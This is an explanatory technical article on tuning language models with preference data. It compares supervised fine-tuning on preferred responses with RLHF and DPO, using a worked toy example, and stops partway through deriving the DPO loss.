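# Tuning generative models on preferred responses, and what comparisons add

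## What does it mean to tune a model on preferred responses?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a large amount of text, most of it from the web. This model can continue almost any passage, but it is often a poor assistant because it ignores instructions, invents facts or rambles. So developers tune it further on examples of the responses that people want.

Such examples often come from people's choices. A person reads a prompt (the question or instruction given to the model) and two or more possible responses, then picks the best. Developers can then train the model to produce the picked response and discard the rest, or they can train on the picked response together with the ones it beat. The first method, preferred-response tuning, is simple and cheap. The second is more complex, and researchers disagree about how much the rejected responses add.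 Both methods also exist for image generators.

### A model as a distribution over responses

The same prompt, entered twice, will usually bring two different responses from a language model, because the software draws each word at random from probabilities that the model computes. Seen this way, as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, the model is a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write the policy as a product:

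$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word), $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The probability of a two-hundred-token response is the product of two hundred factors, nearly all below one, so any particular long response is extremely improbable.

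In a toy example small enough to compute by hand, someone asks, "Can I freeze cooked rice?", and only three responses are possible. Response A is just "Yes." Response B adds how long the rice will keep. Response C adds both that and how to cool the rice before freezing it. The base model, meaning the model before the tuning under discussion, gives A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C, the most useful response, with 0.1.

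### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a list of prompts, each with a response to imitate, and adjusts the parameters so that the policy gives those responses more probability. In preferred-response tuning the response to imitate is the one that the rater picked, written $y_w$ (w for "winner"). Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})\Big]$$

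$\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so every token of the preferred response contributes its own correction. In the toy case, the loss starts at −ln 0.3, or 1.20, if the preferred response is B, and at 2.30 if it is C. The loss reaches zero only when the policy gives the preferred response every time.

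The prompt's tokens do not count towards the loss. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is an open account of how a team at Amazon tuned a public base model. The team's SFT data had 44.5 billion tokens, but only the 27.0 billion in the assistant's turns counted towards the loss.

The training loss does not use rejected responses at all. Probabilities sum to one, so when the preferred response becomes more likely, some other response must become less likely, but the loss does not determine which. In a small experiment, *ORPO* (2024), which proposes a training method of the same name, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. The log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected responses rose together. Both can rise because they make up a tiny part of everything the model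 could write, so the added probability can come from other responses. The toy case has only three responses, which leaves far less room for this.

What SFT pulls the policy towards is easiest to state with the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree everywhere and positive otherwise, and swapping the two generally changes its value. Let $p$ be the distribution of preferred responses to a given prompt in the data. The SFT loss on that prompt equals $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ plus a constant that depends only on the data. The policy that minimizes the loss therefore reproduces $p$, including whatever mix of good and middling responses it contains.

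KL divergence can also measure how much tuning has changed a model. In this use, $p$ is the tuned model and $q$ is the base model, which is called the reference model. In the toy case, moving 0.1 of the total probability from A to C gives a policy with a divergence of 0.05 from the reference, while a policy that always answers C has a divergence of 2.30.

Imitation alone can work well. After SFT alone, the model of Chang and colleagues beat the vendor's tuned release of the same base model on two tests of instruction following, by 5.3 and 24.2 points, although the vendor's release had also gone through reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues' model scored 5.7 points lower on a test of graduate-level science questions. The nine million training examples came from public collections, and other models had written many of the responses, so these results are evidence about SFT in general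 and not about learning from raters' choices in particular.

### What a choice records, and what training keeps

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) outlines how developers plan the collection of preference data. A team first decides which behaviours it wants and what raters should do (compare, edit or label responses). It then recruits and trains the raters, gathers their judgments and filters them. In a comparison, a rater sees one prompt and several candidate responses and picks the one they prefer. The dataset stores the prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (l for "loser").

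Raters can also rank more than two candidates. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine candidates for each prompt. A ranking of $K$ candidates contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so ranking four candidates gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

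If a rater sees responses A and B and picks B, preferred-response tuning keeps the prompt and B but discards A and the fact that it lost. The training example would be the same if B had beaten C, or if a person had written B without any comparison. If a rater ranks nine candidates, tuning keeps only the top one and discards all 36 pairwise comparisons.

Raters pick better candidates more often than worse ones, so the chosen responses are on average better than what the model usually writes. Preferred-response tuning depends on this difference. The people who run the tuning don't have to rate the responses themselves. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a loop in which a model writes many responses to a prompt, a learned judge ranks them, and the best one becomes SFT data.

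*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports 2,357 accepted and 5,329 rejected responses to 2,243 prompts, which form 5,386 preference pairs. A developer who fine-tuned on the accepted responses alone would discard 69% of the responses, but may lose much less than 69% of the dataset's value. An expert wrote the accepted response in 91% of the pairs, and a model could well learn more from one expert answer than from two failed attempts.

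A rejected response is not necessarily bad. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) points out that some rejected responses are incoherent, unsafe or false, while others would be useful under a slightly different prompt. For example, a bare "Yes." is the right reply to someone who asked for a one-word answer. A preferred response is not necessarily good, either. A rater who sees two poor candidates still picks one, and preferred-response tuning then trains the model to imitate it.

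Developers who add comparisons often have open-ended tasks in mind. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the developers of one small language model wanted it to learn a standard of relative quality instead of one target, because a reference response is rarely the only good one in open-ended writing.

### Utility and the Bradley-Terry model

To work out what choices can reveal, one needs a number for how good a response is to a rater. That number is the response's utility, $u(x, y)$. Nobody observes utilities directly. The usual bridge from utilities to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their utilities:

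$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(u(x,y_1) - u(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With a utility difference of 0 each response wins half the comparisons. With a difference of 1 the better response wins 73% of them, and with a difference of 2 it wins 88%. In the toy case A has utility 0, B has 1 and C has 2, which completes the set-up:

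| Response | Utility | Base probability | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | – | 27% | 12% |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 73% | – | 27% |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 88% | 73% | – |

The average utility of the base model's responses is 0.5, and a policy that always answered C would reach 2.

Only differences in utility matter, so adding ten to all three utilities would change none of the percentages, and the scale has no natural zero. This causes practical problems with a reward model, a learned estimate of utility that developers fit to comparisons. Chang and colleagues scored the responses in three public datasets with a single reward model. In HH-RLHF, the preferred responses averaged −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41. In a set of choices from the Arena chatbot comparison site, the averages were 17.06 and 12.08. They warn against ranking the datasets by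 these scores. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero point by shifting their reward model so that responses written by their contractors scored zero on average.

The Bradley-Terry model also equates how consistently people choose an option with how strongly they prefer it. A shopper who finds the same coffee at $3.00 and at $3.01 will nearly always take the cheaper one but hardly care about the difference, yet the formula would assign the two a large utility gap. With real raters, noise is the more familiar problem. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If every pair were equally close and raters decided independently, that rate would mean the better response won about 84% of the time, a utility gap of about 1.6. But real pairs vary, and some of the disagreement comes from people who want different things.

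### Holistic preference capture

A choice between two responses shows only a little of what a person wants. Holistic preference capture means learning the whole pattern of a person's preferences, which has five parts.

- Order. Someone likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than water. A note that she took the tea does not say which of the other two to offer when the tea runs out.
- Strength. A commuter slightly prefers the window seat to the aisle, and greatly prefers either to standing.
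- Dislikes. A guest with a nut allergy takes the fruit salad. A host who remembers only the fruit salad may serve walnut cake next time.
- Trade-offs. A tenant wants a flat that is both cheap and close to work, and the lease she signs shows how much rent she will pay for a shorter commute.
- Differences between people. One member of a household wants the living room at 19 degrees and another at 23, and a thermostat set to 21 suits neither.

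For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected more information about contractors' preferences than it used to train the reward model, which learned only from their rankings. The rankings recorded the order in which contractors preferred the responses. For evaluation, contractors also rated responses from 1 to 7, which gives some information about the strength of their preferences, and recorded dislikes by flagging faults such as invented facts or harmful advice. OpenAI used instructions to settle how to weigh helpfulness against truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first in training, but told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Contractors disagreed with each other on roughly one comparison in four. Later developers have disclosed little more about trade-offs or differences between raters. Chalkidis examined the public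 documents of six model families and found that developers rarely specify which goal should take priority when two conflict, and give few details of how raters' backgrounds might shape the data.

Preferred-response tuning uses even less information for each prompt, because the data include only the top response. The model may still learn some of what is missing from patterns across many prompts. For example, if thousands of preferred responses all avoid harmful advice, a model trained to imitate them can learn to avoid it too, without seeing an example of it. How strongly raters disliked a response is harder to learn this way, because the data omit both the responses they found slightly worse and those they found intolerable.

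### From demonstrations to comparisons

InstructGPT was trained first on demonstrations and then on comparisons. OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of GPT-3 on responses that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. It then fitted a reward model to rankings on 33,000 prompts and trained the policy to score well on it, with a KL penalty for diverging from the SFT model. This second phase is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters preferred the largest resulting model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Many later recipes replaced RLHF with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) follows the common practice of running SFT on the preferred responses first. Recent open recipes still start with SFT but differ in what follows.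 Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, run DPO and then reinforcement learning that relies largely on automatic checks of the answers. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, put the reinforcement learning before DPO, and add a last stage for the smaller of their two models that trains it towards a published charter of principles. Chang and colleagues use no DPO and end with RLHF against a ready-made reward model. Image generators follow a similar order. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) found SFT followed by reinforcement learning, which it defines to include DPO, in all ten of the technical reports that it compared. Among the leading language-model developers, DPO has begun to disappear, according to Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, and Lambert guesses that synthetic data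 now play a much bigger role than human preferences. The "preferred" response is also no longer always one that a rater chose. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response in each pair from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, relying on the difference in size to make the preferred one better.

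## What does a model learn from preferred responses alone?

SFT on preferred responses moves the policy towards the distribution those responses come from. That distribution depends on both what raters like and what they had to choose from. If a canteen serves only soup nine days out of ten, most of the lunches it sells will be soup, whether or not the customers like soup.

The policy cannot lower its loss by leaving out the weaker preferred responses. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that SFT minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model. That divergence becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to a response in the data.

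### Two candidates and one choice

In the toy case, the base model answers "Can I freeze cooked rice?" with A ("Yes.") 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. A, B and C have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the model generates many pairs of responses, all drawn independently. A rater picks one response from each pair according to the Bradley-Terry model, and the developer keeps the winners.

If both draws are the same, that response wins automatically. If they differ by one unit of utility, the better one wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by two, 88%. A and B meet with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.36, because either can come first. A wins 27% of those meetings, which adds 0.097 to its share, and B wins the rest, which adds 0.263. The other pairs work the same way:

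| Pair | Probability | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.36 | 0.360 | – | – |
| A, B | 0.36 | 0.097 | 0.263 | – |
| A, C | 0.12 | 0.014 | – | 0.106 |
| B, B | 0.09 | – | 0.090 | – |
| B, C | 0.06 | – | 0.016 | 0.044 |
| C, C | 0.01 | – | – | 0.010 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.471 | 0.369 | 0.160 |

A policy that exactly matches the preferred responses still produces A ("Yes.") 47% of the time, more often than either of the other two responses, although A has the lowest utility of the three. Average utility rises from 0.50 to 0.69, out of a possible 2.

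Most of A's share of the winners comes from the 36% of cases in which both candidates were A, so the rater had no choice. The other 11 percentage points come from raters who picked A over something better. If the rater were perfectly consistent, A would win 36% of the time, B 45% and C 19%, so B would overtake A, but C would still be the least common.

### The limit on a single round

A general rule explains why C stays rare. Suppose the base model gives a response with probability $p$, and the developer keeps the best of $n$ independent draws. The response cannot win unless the model draws it at least once, so

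$$P(\text{wins}) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np$$

The second inequality holds because the chance that at least one of $n$ draws succeeds cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. One round of selection can therefore multiply a response's probability by at most $n$, whatever the raters prefer. If an excellent response has a probability of one in 10,000, keeping the best of eight raises it to at most one in 1,250. Even with a perfect judge, a developer would need about 6,900 candidates per prompt for that response to be selected half the time.

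With noisy raters the multiplier is smaller. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse what happens when people pick one of several outputs and developers train the next model on the picks. Their example is image services such as Midjourney, which offer four pictures for a prompt and let the user enlarge a favourite. They write the winners' distribution as the base distribution times a factor:

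$$p_{\text{win}}(y) = \pi(y)\,H(y), \qquad H(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n\,e^{u(y)}}{e^{u(y)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} e^{u(y_i)}}\right]$$

The average runs over the other $n-1$ candidates, and the factor lies between 0 and $n$. As $n$ grows, the factor approaches $e^{u(y)}$ divided by the average of $e^{u}$ under the base model. In the toy case, this limit gives win probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. So with raters this noisy, C would not be the most common winner in one round, even with unlimited candidates.

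Training on the winners of such a selection is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or best-of-n distillation. According to *BOND* (2024), the developers of RAFT and of Meta's Llama 2 both did this in 2023. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) states that one round makes the tuned model only as good as best-of-n sampling from the original model.

The best-of-n policy is still a good target. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the base model is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. For eight candidates the bound is 1.20, so the model does not move far and should keep most of its abilities. The paper also proves that the best-of-n policy beats the base model in at most $n/(n+1)$ of comparisons, or 89% for eight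 candidates. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) finds that if no single response is very likely, no policy with the same KL divergence can improve on the best-of-n win rate by even one percentage point. But win rate counts narrow and large wins equally, so this result does not help someone who wants the rare, much better response.

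Gui and colleagues had Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, write eight responses to each prompt, then fine-tuned it on the best one. In theory, the best-of-8 distribution minimizes this supervised fine-tuning loss. In practice, the tuned model was only marginally better than the original, and they concluded that supervised fine-tuning uses the data inefficiently. The model improved much more when they also used the worst of the eight responses.

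### Supply and preference

A developer who has only the preferred responses cannot tell whether a response is common because raters liked it or because they saw it often. Three quite different groups of raters could have produced the same preferred set:

| Raters' taste | Candidates shown (A, B, C) | Preferred responses (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| C best, A worst | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.47, 0.37, 0.16 |
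| Indifferent | 0.47, 0.37, 0.16 | 0.47, 0.37, 0.16 |
| A best, C worst | 0.34, 0.38, 0.28 | 0.47, 0.37, 0.16 |

The first row is the toy case. In the second, raters choose at random, so the winners have the same distribution as the candidates. In the third, the utilities are reversed, and A is common among the winners because people like short answers. SFT has the same target in all three cases. More data would not help, because a larger preferred set would only give more precise estimates of the same three proportions.

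This matters most when the developer is deciding what to do next. In the first case the developer should push the model towards C, and in the third towards A. The preferred set supports both decisions equally well, so the developer can't use it to choose between them. The problem is worse when the candidates for each prompt are similar, because the rater's choice then has little effect on what the developer keeps.

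### Incidental features

Suppose the base model opens 70% of its responses with "Great question!", good and bad ones alike, and raters do not care. Then 70% of the preferred responses will also open that way, and SFT will train the model on the phrase as well as on the useful advice that follows. If the preferred responses came from the base model itself, the rate stays at 70%. If they came from another model or from paid writers, the tuned model picks up that source's habits. A rejected set in which 70% of the responses also began with "Great question!" would have shown that the phrase made no difference to raters.

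Repeating the selection does not remove such habits. Ferbach and colleagues proved that repeated selection leads to the base model's distribution, restricted to the responses with the highest utility. Among those responses, 70% would still begin with "Great question!". One advantage is that features nobody asked to change mostly stay the same. By contrast, in the experiments of Gui and colleagues, DPO runs with win rates comparable to their method's nearly doubled the average response length.

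SFT copies more literally on real data than in the toy case. The proportions 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16 describe many choices on one prompt, but a real dataset often has only one preferred response per prompt. SFT then treats any other response to that prompt as an error, even an equally good paraphrase. The calculation cannot predict how the model will generalise to new prompts.

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, try to soften this target. They give one copy of the model the reference response as part of its prompt, then train a second copy, which gets only the original prompt, to match the first copy's probabilities for each next token. Plausible alternatives therefore keep some probability. Qwen and Llama models trained this way learned new tasks better than with SFT and generally lost less of their general abilities. But the method preserves alternatives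 that were already likely under the model, which may not be the ones raters would like.

### Dividing winners by candidates

The confusion disappears if the developer knows how often each candidate came up. In the toy case, dividing each response's share of the winners by its share of the candidates gives 0.79 for A, 1.23 for B and 1.60 for C, which is the right order. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that, with two or more candidates, this ratio ranks responses by utility if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to larger sets. With two candidates, half the ratio is the response's average win rate against a random candidate, which is 39% for A, 62% for B and 80% for C.

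A set of preferred responses can contain a comparison even if it includes no rejected ones. The comparison is the ratio of a response's probability among the winners to its probability among all candidates. A developer who drew the candidates from one model and kept a copy can compute the probability among candidates, but not if they came from several unrecorded models or from human writers. The probability among winners is harder to find because the same long response almost never appears twice, so nobody can count how often it wins. A second model has to estimate it. The SFT policy provides such an estimate, so comparing its probabilities with the base model's gives an approximate ranking.

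SFT does not use the ratio. Its target is the distribution of preferred responses, which depends partly on how often each response appeared among the candidates. Adding rejected responses does not always change this target. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's ideal policy is also the distribution of preferred responses if the rejected responses are random draws from the reference model and DPO's strength parameter is set to 1. Such draws reflect the distribution of candidates, which the reference model already represents.

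### Repeated selection

If one round moves the policy only part of the way, a developer can run another. The tuned model draws two new candidates, a rater picks one, and training starts again from the new winners. A's share in the second round is 0.471² for the pairs of two As, plus 2 × 0.471 × 0.369 × 0.269 for wins over B, plus 2 × 0.471 × 0.160 × 0.119 for wins over C, or 0.33 in total. Further rounds, if SFT fits the winners perfectly each time, give:

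| Round | A | B | C | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 1.37 |

By the fourth round, the best response is also the most common. Ferbach and colleagues proved that further rounds eventually leave only the responses with the highest utility. They also found that, with very many candidates per choice, $t$ rounds of selection and SFT lead to the same policy as RLHF with a KL penalty of strength $1/t$. In principle, then, a developer can match RLHF without including rejected responses in the loss.

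Each round still depends on someone comparing new candidates and removing the losers, so four rounds need four sets of judgments. A reward model reduces the work of judging, but developers usually train reward models on both preferred and rejected responses.

Repeated tuning also narrows what a model produces. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes an image generator retrained repeatedly on curated pictures from CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes. The curation favoured aeroplanes, and the generator produced more and more of them. Wei and colleagues add that users' tastes may drift towards whatever the model shows them. In their model of this process, if an output has a large enough early lead in both what the system produces and what users like, it eventually displaces everything else.

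Mixing unselected data into each round prevents the collapse, but it also limits the gains. If half of each round's training data in the toy case came from the original base model, the policy would settle at about 0.46, 0.34 and 0.20, with "Yes." still the most common answer. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes a way to keep more variety by training the model for best-of-n and continuing to use best-of-n after training. The model then needs only one good response among its $n$ attempts, and the others can differ.

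### Reweighting the SFT loss

Another line of work keeps the preferred responses as they are and changes how strongly SFT learns from each token. It starts from an argument by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, who rewrite the SFT update as if it were reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y_w]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

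In this reading, the model samples a response and gets a reward only if it matches the preferred one exactly. The reward is one divided by the response's probability, so in the toy case it is 1.7 for A and 10 for C. Wu and colleagues blame this for unstable training and for overfitting to unlikely responses. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels the division by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability, which the update treats as a constant:

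$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t\Big], \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) marks the part treated as a constant. The huge rewards are somewhat less of a problem than they sound, because the model rarely samples the unlikely responses that receive them, and on average the two effects cancel. For a single token with probability $p$, SFT pushes up the score by an amount proportional to $1-p$, and DFT by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$. When $p$ is 1%, DFT's push is a hundred times weaker, so DFT does little to raise the probability of tokens the model rates as unlikely.

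The results depend heavily on the task:

| Training data | Test | Before tuning | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked maths solutions | Average of five maths benchmarks | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Top-rated responses from UltraFeedback | HumanEval (programming) | 62.2 | 54.9 | 67.7 |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions | 31.2 | 36.6 | 30.1 |

The maths row is for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the programming row for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The programming row is the closest to preferred-response tuning, because UltraFeedback is a dataset of rated responses and Wu and colleagues kept only the highest-rated one for each prompt. SFT on those responses made the model worse at programming, and DFT made it better. On factual questions, SFT does better than DFT, because a model that lacks a fact gives the right answer a low probability and hardly learns it from DFT.

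Wu and colleagues also tried rejection sampling on the maths model. They drew four answers to each of 100,000 questions and kept the correct ones, about 140,000 in all. Plain SFT on these answers scored 24.0 and DFT scored 35.4, while DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers scored 23.2. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples new answers during training, scored 32.0. How the model learned from the good answers mattered more here than whether it saw bad ones, but the experiment used one small model and checked answers automatically instead of using human preferences.

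DFT does not solve the problem of supply and preference, and it can make it worse. It multiplies the update by the probability, so the model maximises the average probability of the preferred responses instead of their average log-probability. If each response in the toy case were a single token, that average would be 0.47 π(A) + 0.37 π(B) + 0.16 π(C), which is highest when the model always answers "Yes." Favouring the most common response may do little harm in maths, because the most common next step in a set of correct solutions is usually a good one.

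*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in practice. During DFT, the probabilities of tokens that the model initially favoured rose quickly to nearly 1, while those of the tokens it had ranked lowest fell towards zero. The paper's method calculates the weights using a frozen copy of the starting model, so that they cannot reinforce themselves. On medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B scored 31.4 before tuning, 33.4 after SFT and 35.8 with the frozen weights. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, replacing DFT's weights with frozen ones raised the share of maths problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 14.8 points.

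Other developers limit the drift in different ways. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), a vendor's account of tuning a 744-billion-parameter model, combines DFT's weights with a KL penalty against the starting model. *GFT* (2026) applies the weights only to tokens below a confidence threshold and trains on the rest at full strength. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, giving less weight to a problem the more often the model already solves it, on the grounds that SFT spends as much effort on problems the model has mastered as on those it cannot solve.

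## How do training methods use the rejected response?

Raters who like C best, raters who like A best and raters who choose at random can all produce the same set of preferred responses if the model shows them different mixes of candidates. The rejected responses make it possible to tell these raters apart. When the choice is between A ("Yes.") and B, raters who like C best choose A 27% of the time, raters who choose at random 50%, and raters who like A best 73%. These rates don't depend on how often the model writes A, because they count only comparisons between A and B.

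RLHF and DPO both use this information. The calculations below reuse the toy case, in which A, B and C have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the raters.

### Fitting utilities to pairs

RLHF begins by fitting a reward model, $r_\phi(x,y)$, to the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from an SFT model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. They used 6 billion parameters, because training a reward model with 175 billion could be unstable. Training minimises this loss over the pairs:

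$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome, with the difference between two scores as the predictor. If the scores are equal, the loss on a pair is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

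The gaps between the reward model's scores depend on how consistently raters prefer one response to another. B beats A in 73% of their comparisons, and the gap that minimises the average loss is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. C beats A in 88%, which gives a gap of about 2. The fitted scores for A, B and C are therefore 0, 1 and 2, plus any shared constant. The developer has recovered the utilities, which can't be inferred from the preferred responses alone.

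This requires enough comparisons between the relevant responses. Of 1,000 pairs drawn from the toy model, about 360 compare A with B, but only 60 compare B with C. An estimate of the gap between B and C from those 60 pairs alone would have a standard error of about 0.3. A real reward model also learns from other prompts, which helps with rare responses if the prompts are similar.

Pairs of responses from the same ranking are highly correlated, so more comparisons do not always provide more independent evidence. Ouyang and colleagues found that this correlation made their reward model overfit after a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. They therefore processed all the pairs for each prompt together.

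### Maximising reward with a KL penalty

The policy then trains against the reward model. The aim is a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety. Without it, the policy would maximize its reward by always giving the response with the highest score, even if that score were a mistake.

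Developers cannot optimise this objective by ordinary gradient descent, because the policy generates discrete words. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes the response more likely if the score is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower. The rejected responses affect this stage only through the reward model, which they helped train and which can now give a low score to a new response that no rater has judged.

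The best policy has a simple formula. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x)$, gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

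The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The policy affects only the KL term, which is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, each extra unit of utility multiplies a response's relative probability by $e$, or about 2.7. The base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.6, 0.82 and 0.74, which sum to 2.15, and dividing by that sum gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With $\beta = 0.5$ the multiplier is 7.4 per unit:

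| Policy | A | B | C | Average utility | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| SFT on preferred responses, one round | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |

SFT on the winners of two draws can at most double C's probability, to 0.20, however consistent the raters are. RLHF doesn't have this limit, because it can use the same pairs to estimate how much better C is, then raise C's probability by an amount that depends on that estimate and $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the result matches one round of selection from unlimited candidates.

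The benefit of the extra movement depends on how accurate the utilities are. An error of 0.3 in a utility gap multiplies the relative probability of two responses by 1.3 at $\beta = 1$, by 1.8 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by 20 at $\beta = 0.1$. SFT moves the model less, so a mistaken judgment does less damage.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues read the formula for the optimum backwards. If a reward function determines the best policy, the best policy also reveals the reward function. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

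$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. Fortunately, it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

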